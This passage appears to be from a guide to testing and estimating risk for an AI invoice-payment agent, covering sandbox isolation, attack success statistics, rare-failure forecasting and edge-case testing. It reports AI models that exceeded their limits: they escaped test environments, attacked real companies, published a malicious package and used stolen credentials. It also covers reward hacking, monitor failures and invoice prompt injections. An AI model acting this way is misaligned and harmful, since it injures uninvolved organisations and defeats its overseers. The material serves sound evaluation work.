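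Secrecy makes both hard to judge. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that outside evaluations were often opaque. The UK institute had published results for five models without naming them, and other researchers could not corroborate the findings of private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The institute has since been more open at least once, publishing a report in August 2026 on an incident in its own testing of a named model, Claude Mythos 5.

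Access and control matter as much as openness. For a review of Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, METR received wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can request outside reviews of its risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This limits Anthropic's control over the choice, but the reviews are not fully independent because Anthropic still selects the reviewers.

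A buyer who receives an outside report on the invoice agent should ask who paid for it, which version the evaluators tested and whether they were free to publish an unfavorable result. The buyer should also ask how the evaluators ran the test, because a mistake by an evaluator can do serious damage.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models went on to reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

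In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, bringing the total to seven runs. The same outside partner had built all the tests. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

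In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. By late July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

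Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

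A separate UK test supports the view that misconfiguration wasn't the only problem. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Still, Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents in its own tests.

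Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside partners. The following checks for the invoice agent are based on those practices, except the fourth, which comes from the Opus 4.7 incident.

1. Replace the bank, the email server and the ledger with simulated copies, and block the internet.
2. Before every test, try to reach an outside website and to send one cent to an account the company owns. Both attempts should fail.
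3. Have the attacking model try to escape, under close human supervision and inside a second isolated environment. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
4. Check that no invented supplier name, web address or account number belongs to anyone real.
5. Confirm that each task has a solution inside the test environment, since a model that can't find one may look elsewhere.
6. State what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
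7. Monitor actions and network traffic live, and stop the run automatically if it crosses a limit.

The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that one set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

The sixth check creates a difficulty because testers who add safety instructions to the invoice agent's own prompt are no longer testing the version that the company will release. They can instead give the extra instructions to the attacking model, leave the agent's prompt unchanged and rely on isolation to contain the agent. Simulating the bank can also distort the results, because a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

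### Recording and reproducing findings

For every attempt, the testers should save the exact input, the route, the version of the agent, its settings, every tool call and the outcome. This includes failed attempts, because calculating an attack success rate requires the total number of attempts. The testers should log network connections separately. Anthropic's first review used an AI-driven search to find runs that might have had internet access. It missed a set of these runs, including the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only while collecting transcripts for METR.

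A second person should then repeat each successful attack several times in fresh sessions. If the invoice with hidden text works in three out of ten repeats, the finding is still serious, because a fraudster can send ten invoices. If the attack never works again, the testers should keep it on file as unconfirmed and check whether someone changed the agent or its settings in the meantime.

Next, the testers remove parts of the attack until it stops working. Suppose the agent still pays the wrong account when the message about new bank details is in ordinary black text. Then the problem is that the agent accepts bank details from a document that has no authority to change them, and a filter for white text won't fix it.

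### Scoring the request and the response

Each successful attack also needs a severity rating. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends two scores for each conversation. The first rates what the user asked for. Graders assign it before reading the response, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The second rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm.

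The two scores together determine the severity. If a model writes a working tool that scans for security flaws, the finding is of medium severity when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders also score the conversation as a whole, since three harmless-looking answers may add up to a working weapon. The company could adapt the method to invoices like this:

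| What the document asks for | Agent sends it to a clerk | Agent changes the supplier's record | Agent pays as asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the account on file | Failure: needless delay | Medium | Correct |
| Payment to a new account, with no other sign of fraud | Correct | Medium | High |
| Payment to a new account, with a forged or hidden instruction | Correct | High | Critical |

The top left cell counts over-refusals, where the agent rejects a legitimate request. Without that cell, an agent that never paid anyone would get a perfect score. The saboteur also wants the agent to over-refuse. Oathout and colleagues count refusals of legitimate requests as failures and write four versions of each topic to check that a model's caution rises with the risk. The company could likewise pair each fake notice of new bank details with an ordinary invoice from the same supplier.

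Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such testing is necessary. In September 2026, three of its employees ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse on six models. An AI judge marked a response as a violation if it had an offensive purpose and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, an open-weight one that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

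These rates don't measure how many legitimate requests the best two models refused. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code. The study is better evidence of large differences between models than of how well any of them would withstand a persistent attacker.

Developers have had to reduce over-refusal before releasing a defence. An early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the invoice agent would hold back 100 of its 200,000 invoices a year. At 2%, it would hold back 4,000, which would still leave the clerks with a lot of work.

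The later filters also went through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without any attack getting answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An attack that worked on seven of the eight would not have counted as a success, so the invoice company should report partial successes as well as complete ones.

### Fixing the agent and attacking it again

Developers can train a model to resist the attacks that succeeded, then generate new attacks and repeat, as Anthropic has done with one model attacking another. After each fix to the invoice agent, the testers should rerun the old attacks to check that they no longer work. But testing only against the same list makes a system look safer than it is, because developers can fix everything on the list while real attackers try other attacks.

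Anthropic's work on filters that protect hidden reasoning shows how much results from fixed and adaptive attacks can differ. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as the filters improved. The gain was much smaller against Anvil, which adapts its attacks. On Opus 5.5, the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak rose a little over threefold, from 2,631 to 9,003. 智东西 also reports that in real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and from 33.8% to zero on another. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so the new filters don't account for all of that decline.

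Some fixes are harder to get round than others. The company could train the agent to ignore hidden text, but a fraudster might then put the same instruction in an email. A rule in the payment software that allows transfers only to accounts a clerk has verified would block the payment in either case, even if the agent followed the instruction. The testers should then attack the rule, for example by trying to get a false account verified. They should also rerun the legitimate invoices, because a rule that compares account numbers too literally could hold up payment to an honest supplier who types the number with spaces.

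## Estimating risk from attack results

Suppose testers attack the invoice agent 4,000 times and 20 of the attacks succeed, a success rate of 0.5%. A fraudster can keep trying and needs only one payment, so the company also has to know how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

### From one attempt to many

An attack goal is a single result that an attacker wants, such as getting the agent to replace one supplier's bank details. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the zero-failure calculation. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

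1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.5%, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, so a fraudster who learns from each failure may do better.

People use "attack success rate" for both the rate of violations per chat and the share of agents that attackers eventually break. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes the results of Gray Swan's public contests as one violation every 25 chats, or about 4% per chat, and also as a 100% success rate, meaning that participants eventually broke every agent.

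Mixing the two can invalidate a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each harmful question and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. They also put unaltered harmful questions to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. This is close to the 88% that another study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although the two studies used different judges.

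Some attackers, such as a dishonest supplier, can't risk repeated failures, so reliability matters more to them than persistence. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a goal as achieved only if all *k* attempts succeed, which has probability *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five.

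### When some goals are harder than others

The 39% also depends on every goal being equally hard. If 90% of the goals are immune and each attempt at the other 10% succeeds 5% of the time, the average is still 0.5% per attempt, but even a very persistent attacker can achieve only a tenth of the goals.

| Attempts at each goal | Goals reached if all are equally hard | Goals reached if 90% are immune |
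|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

If the 4,000 attacks were 100 attempts at each of 40 goals, the testers would expect 20 successes in both cases. Those successes would be spread over about 16 goals if all the goals were equally hard, but would all fall on four if most goals were immune. The company can tell these cases apart only if the testers report results for each goal. Four weak goals may share a cause that engineers can fix directly, such as text inside scanned logos, whereas 16 scattered ones call for a general defence.

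Without a breakdown by goal, an average success rate of 0.5% per attempt could mean that attackers achieve anywhere from 0.5% to 39% of their goals within 100 attempts. The low end applies if attackers achieve a few goals on every attempt and never achieve the rest.

Real results show the same pattern. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a report in The Decoder on an older model, gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every goal had been equally hard, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

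Testers can use results from a small number of attempts to estimate success over many more if they model how difficulty varies between goals. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the share of goals that no attempt has achieved then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of attempts and α describes how many goals are very hard. If 80% of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 40% will remain unachieved after 1,000.

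Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an error of 12 points, largely because this assigns zero chance of success to any request for which all 100 attempts failed. They also found that one attack method was less successful than another at the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on one attempt may not hold for an attacker who makes many.

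The beta model implies that repeated attacks on the invoice agent will eventually achieve every goal. If a rule in the payment software makes some goals impossible, the model will overstate the long-run risk, so the testers should leave those goals out of the fit.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 invoices may miss a kind of failure that will occur among the 200,000 invoices the agent handles in a year. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures. It relies on the fact that an input can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if a single run goes well.

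1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as those the model will receive after release.
2. For each query, estimate *p*, the probability of the bad output. Testers can run the query many times or, more cheaply, use the model's own word probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific bad answer.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
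5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release. Converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. The extremes of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

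For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 test invoices makes the agent fail in 1% of runs and the tenth worst in 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here goes through only those two points. From the tenth worst invoice (the top 1%) to the worst (the top 0.1%), −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. It falls by a third of its current value for each further factor of ten. At 200,000 invoices it reaches about 1.8, so the forecast is that the worst invoice of the year will make the agent fail about 16% of the time.

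Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across all *n* queries. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over every query, and it can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a bad output.

Tests of the method on Claude models from 2024 used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The Gumbel method also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72%. Forecasts this rough can distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 1,000, but they can't show that the invoice agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

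The method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the sample. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled, so an extrapolation from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

Jones and colleagues used the probability of one handwritten bad answer in most of their experiments, although they point out that a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version is 20 times as likely as the real model to give a particular bad answer, the answer counts as one twentieth of a failure.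 The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the real model repeatedly.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to accurately predict the worst risk among held-back queries. But this was an easier test than forecasting a year of use, because the held-back set was little more than twice the size of the sample and both came from rewordings of the same 309 harmful questions.

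Their experiments with rewording show that testing a single version of each input can miss a serious risk. One question had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a rewording with the same meaning had a 19% chance. The invoice agent's behavior might differ just as much when two suppliers announce a credit note in different words.

A company that rents a model can't build an unsafe version of it, because that requires access to the model's internal values. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version, but it also uses the model's internal signals to spot half-written answers that are likely to go wrong.

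*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare, severe results using only the model's answers. The researchers find the most severe tenth of results, generate more inputs like those that caused them, find the most severe tenth again and multiply the shares. Three stages reach results with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They warn that the estimate depends on the artificial prompts they start from and doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. An automated attacker has a similar limitation, since it searches for failures without estimating how common they are.

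### How testers report on current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests, with reports on 78 models by early December 2026. These are its results for three models from November:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

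The misuse columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the model's safeguards. Reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, so it isn't an attack success rate. Even with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons, jailbreaks could succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of the goals within 100 attempts at each, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

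The tracker also includes public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes. In November's contest, Hazard Hunt, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so a result also depends on who was attacking. Each attempt in the contest is a single message, whereas the misuse benchmarks include attacks over several messages.

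### Why two testers' scores are rarely comparable

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, PromptArmor, tests whether attacks hidden in long business tasks lead to results such as stolen data or ransomware. It reports attack success rates of 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer can't compare these figures with Gray Swan's misuse rates to decide which model is safer, because resisting a hidden instruction and refusing to help with a weapon are different abilities.

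Even testers with the same goal may define success differently. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Under that rule, an attack that got the invoice agent to pay a fraudster would count as a failure if the agent mentioned the payment in its daily summary, even though the money would be gone.

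The attacker's budget can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested the same models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two rankings differed. Scores also depend on testers' access to the agent's instructions and logs.

The judge's errors can also make equal failure rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are more often false alarms on the first system and missed failures on the second. To compare two invoice agents, the company should therefore test both on the same goals with the same number of attempts, and check the judge's errors separately on each.

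### Adding exposure and harm

All these figures come from people who were asked to attack, so they don't measure how often criminals will try. An agent's vulnerability does no harm if nobody attacks it.

That is true, but an attack success rate still measures how well the system resists a stated amount of effort. To turn resistance into risk, the company has to add estimates of exposure and harm:

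Expected yearly loss = attack campaigns per year × chance that a campaign succeeds × loss per success

Suppose the company expects 20 campaigns a year, each with 100 attempts at one goal, and would lose $50,000 to each successful one. If all goals are equally hard, about eight campaigns will succeed and cost $400,000. If 90% of goals are immune and the fraudsters choose goals at random, about two will succeed and cost $100,000. But if the fraudsters have learned which goals are weak, nearly all 20 will succeed and cost about $1 million, so the agent with fewer weak goals could lose the company more money.

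The number of campaigns is usually the least certain of the three inputs. The company can start from the fake invoices its clerks have caught, but those records leave out the ones they missed, and more criminals may try once they learn that an AI agent makes the payments, so the company should calculate the loss for a range of campaign counts. It has more control over harm, which it can reduce, for example, by limiting how much the agent can pay without approval.

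### What a failed attack campaign shows

One confirmed break proves that an attack is possible, but a campaign that finds none is harder to interpret. After 100 failed attempts at a goal, the zero-failure bound puts *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, below about 3%. If *p* were 3%, a fraudster with 100 attempts would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show that this fraudster has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,840 failed attempts at the same goal, which is realistic only with an automated attacker.

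Even that calculation assumes that the fraudster's attacks resemble the testers'. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that resisted every attack in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher then designed an attack specifically for that agent, and it worked in most of the few tries made. Running the same 72 scenarios more times would not have revealed the flaw.

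In a contest held with Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks that beat robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If testers use only attacks that broke weaker agents, a stronger agent's resistance to them is poor evidence that it is safe.

The company can check whether its testers are good enough by giving them a copy of the agent with a known flaw, without telling them what the flaw is. If they miss it, their failure to break the real agent means little. Their failure would be much more informative if they found the planted flaw on the first day, then spent three weeks adapting their attacks to the real agent and made 6,000 attempts at each of the 40 goals without getting a payment through.

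## Finding edge cases and deciding which ones matter

Honest suppliers can also send invoices that the agent gets wrong, but they aren't trying to cause errors, so the company can use past invoices to estimate how often each kind will arrive. If 200 of last year's 200,000 invoices were in currencies with three decimal places, next year's number will probably be similar. Last year's fake invoices are a less reliable guide, because fraudsters send more of whichever kinds succeed.

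The company can estimate a maximum frequency even for kinds of invoice it has never seen. If a random sample of 3,000 invoices contains none of a certain kind, the zero-failure bound implies that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 invoices are of that kind, or 200 a year.

### Classes and boundaries

Testers can't try every possible invoice, so they divide invoices into classes that the agent should treat alike and test a few from each. They also test both sides of every boundary between classes. Suppose the company requires a purchase order for any invoice of $10,000 or more. The testers would send invoices for $9,999.99, $10,000.00 and $10,000.01, each without a purchase order. An agent that misreads the rule as "more than $10,000" fails only on the $10,000.00 invoice.

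This method is weaker for agents than for ordinary software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods depend on testers being able to divide up or otherwise bound a system's range of behaviour, so that a sample can represent the whole. But an agent chooses which sources to consult and may keep notes between tasks, so the invoice is only part of its input. It could treat two identical $10,000 invoices differently because of a note it made about the supplier in March. The testers should therefore run the boundary cases twice, once with empty notes and once with notes from several months of work.

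### Combinations of factors

Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. An agent might read faint scans and Portuguese invoices correctly but misread a faint scan of a Portuguese invoice. If testers describe invoices by ten factors, such as language, currency and scan quality, and each factor has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) combinations.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 720 pairs. Each invoice covers 45 of them, so at least 16 invoices are necessary, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Testers call such a set of invoices a covering array. According to NIST, its size grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of values per factor and *t* the number of factors in each combination.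 Covering every triple instead of every pair therefore takes roughly four times as many invoices here, while including an eleventh factor adds only a few.

The right value of *t* depends on how many factors must combine to make software fail. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) summarised six studies of this question. The table gives the share of failures that each number of factors was enough to trigger.

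| Software | One | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

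Testing only pairs of factors could have missed between 3% and 47% of these failures. Researchers had planted the collision-avoidance errors, and the others arose naturally. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the interaction rule and concludes that covering all combinations of four to six factors gives very strong assurance, though no guarantee.

All six studies concern conventional software, in which programmers write explicit conditions such as "if the amount is over $10,000 and the supplier is foreign". Researchers do not appear to have repeated the count for machine learning. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used combinations to choose test images for a model that reads handwritten digits. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project by NIST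 and Virginia Tech, measures how well test data cover the combinations a system may meet. Neither counts what triggers failures, and a NIST presentation by Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak lists empirical studies of autonomous systems as still planned.

The nearest evidence suggests that covering pairs works less well for AI. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small vision models 1,500 questions about images, under 400 combinations of image damage and typing errors. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without changes and with each change alone. For two of the models, 26–29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, though fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. Covering arrays of 25 tests found only 51–57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the most severe changes first found 61–68%, and for those two models, testing first the combinations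 that had caused problems in other models found about 80%.

Failures clustered on particular questions, so the invoice testers should apply their combinations to many different invoices instead of one template. They should also keep the combinations that made earlier versions of the agent fail and try those first on the next version.

To find out which factors interact, testers can use a check from *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026). Suppose the agent gets 98% of faint scans and 97% of Portuguese invoices right. If the two difficulties are independent, it should get 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, of faint Portuguese scans right. A much lower result means that the difficulties interact and need testing together. Arif and colleagues also trained a model to predict the effect of three or four simultaneous changes from tests of one or two, with an error below 7%. Its predictions can help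 testers choose which combinations to test, but they are far too rough to check a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the researchers tried the model on image and text classifiers rather than agents.

### Tests that need no reference answer

Working out the correct payment for each test invoice takes an accountant's time. Metamorphic testing avoids this by changing an input in a known way and checking that the output changes as it should. Three computer scientists, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, proposed the method in 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have used it since, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The invoice testers could check that:

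- saving an invoice in a different file format leaves the payment unchanged
- adding a $100 credit note lowers the payment by $100
- reordering the lines leaves each line with the same cost code

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the first of these checks to language models that process documents. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the system's final state instead of the wording of the answer. The invoice testers should therefore compare payments and ledger entries rather than the agent's summaries.

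An earlier method, CheckList (2020), tested language software on abilities such as handling negation and typing errors. It tested each ability largely in isolation, according to *TESTNAV* (2026), whereas newer methods also cover combinations of abilities and whole agents.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three models that are now old, including GPT-4 (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). The tests flagged a failure 18% of the time. When the researchers checked 967 of the flags by hand, 62% were real failures. False alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". A person should therefore look at a sample of the altered invoices before anyone counts failures.

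Cho and colleagues also compared the flags with an answer key for the original inputs. In about 11% of the tests, the original answer was correct but the metamorphic test failed, so checking against the key alone would have missed the problem. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the metamorphic test passed. For example, an invoice agent that always leaves out delivery charges would pass the file-format test because it would pay the same wrong amount both times.

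### Past mistakes and weak spots

Complaints and incident logs contain cases that testers might never think of. Suppose a supplier complained that the clerks had paid its former owner after a merger. The testers can turn that complaint into a test case and write variations, such as a merger in which the name changes but the bank account doesn't. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes SERA, a system that automates part of this work. A language model searches performance logs for patterns of failure and then retrieves similar scenarios from a database.

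Suppliers are more likely to complain about an underpayment than an overpayment, so the testers should also search the ledger for refunds and corrections. Even then, the records show only what went wrong for clerks, and the agent may have trouble with different invoices.

The testers can find those by sorting the agent's test results by supplier, language, layout and so on, and looking for groups with unusually many errors. However, some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose the agent has a 4% chance of failing on any invoice and the testers split 5,000 results into 200 groups of 25. About three groups will have four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 16%, even though no group is harder than another. The testers should therefore draw fresh invoices from each suspicious group before concluding that the agent has a weakness there.

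### Simulated and generated cases

Some edge cases come from the agent's environment. The bank's system might accept a transfer but stop responding before it sends a confirmation, and an agent that tries again would pay twice. Testers can create that situation with a simulated bank. Sully and Mohiuddin's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* recommends simulation for finding edge cases, alongside fixed test sets, human review and red teaming. The work on self-driving cars that inspired this advice relied on finding rare, dangerous situations. Random simulation may seldom produce them because it doesn't target edge cases.

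Guided search uses early results to choose later tests. In *STELLAR*, a study by BMW and the Technical University of Munich, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots and in-car assistants this way. They described requests to the car assistants by 13 features, such as venue type, the speaker's politeness and misheard words, which gave more than 11 million combinations. Simple rules removed impossible ones, such as a request for a repair shop that specified a cuisine. A language model wrote requests from the remaining combinations, and the search repeatedly mixed and altered those that had produced the worst answers. On average, it found 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods. It also beat a method based on combinations of four features, although random testing sometimes found a wider variety of failures on weaker models.

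For the invoice agent, the search might discover that long invoices cause occasional errors, then that long invoices with two tax rates cause more.

Another model can write test cases that people tend to neglect. *EDGEGEN* (2026) compared ten human-written cases for a customer-service agent with ten generated ones. The human-written cases were mostly requests that the agent should approve, while half the generated ones required it to refuse or to verify a claim first. A similar test for the invoice agent would be a bill with a late-payment fee, where the agent should check the ledger for whether the company paid late.

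Generated cases can also test the instructions themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study by researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and other groups, looked for conflicts between the principles that AI companies set for their models. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models express in real conversations.
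2. They had three models write requests that forced a choice between the two values, then rewrite them to favour one side.
3. They put the requests to twelve models and measured how strongly each answer favoured either value.
4. They selected requests on which the models disagreed, and had three AI judges check OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published rules.

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests produced substantial disagreement. The judges faulted all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of the requests where those models disagreed strongly with each other, compared with 0.7% where they mostly agreed. Many of these cases exposed contradictions or unclear wording in the rules.

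The invoice agent's instructions might tell it to take every early-payment discount and also never to pay before the warehouse confirms delivery. A generated invoice could offer a 2% discount, expiring today, on goods that haven't arrived. If several models handle this invoice differently, the company should probably rewrite the instructions before it blames the agent.

Generated cases have the same gaps as the model that writes them. A model that rarely produces three-decimal currencies won't generate many dinar invoices, and an agent built on the same model may be bad at reading them. Zhang and colleagues used three generators partly because each tended to produce certain topics and styles. Some generated cases are also unrealistic. Two experts reviewed 50 of the requests in the *STELLAR* study and judged 6.5% of them invalid on average.

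### From a hard test set to a yearly estimate

A good set of edge cases contains far more difficult invoices than the agent will meet in use, so its raw error rate is too high. Testers can correct for this if they know how common each type is. They multiply the error rate for each type by that type's share of real invoices, then add up the results:

Estimated error rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

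For each invoice type, *w* is its share of real invoices and *p* is its measured error rate. Suppose the company tests 1,000 invoices and assigns each to only one of three types.

| Type | Invoices a year | Errors in the test | Expected errors a year | Cost per error | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 191,800 | 10 of 500 | 3,836 | $10 | $38,360 |
| With a credit note | 8,000 | 80 of 400 | 1,600 | $200 | $320,000 |
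| Three-decimal currency | 200 | 50 of 100 | 100 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |

The raw error rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. The reweighted estimate is 0.959 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% + 0.001 × 50%, or about 2.8%, which is lower than the clerks' 4%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 4.0%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary invoices because they have by far the largest weight, so testing more dinar invoices would hardly narrow the interval.

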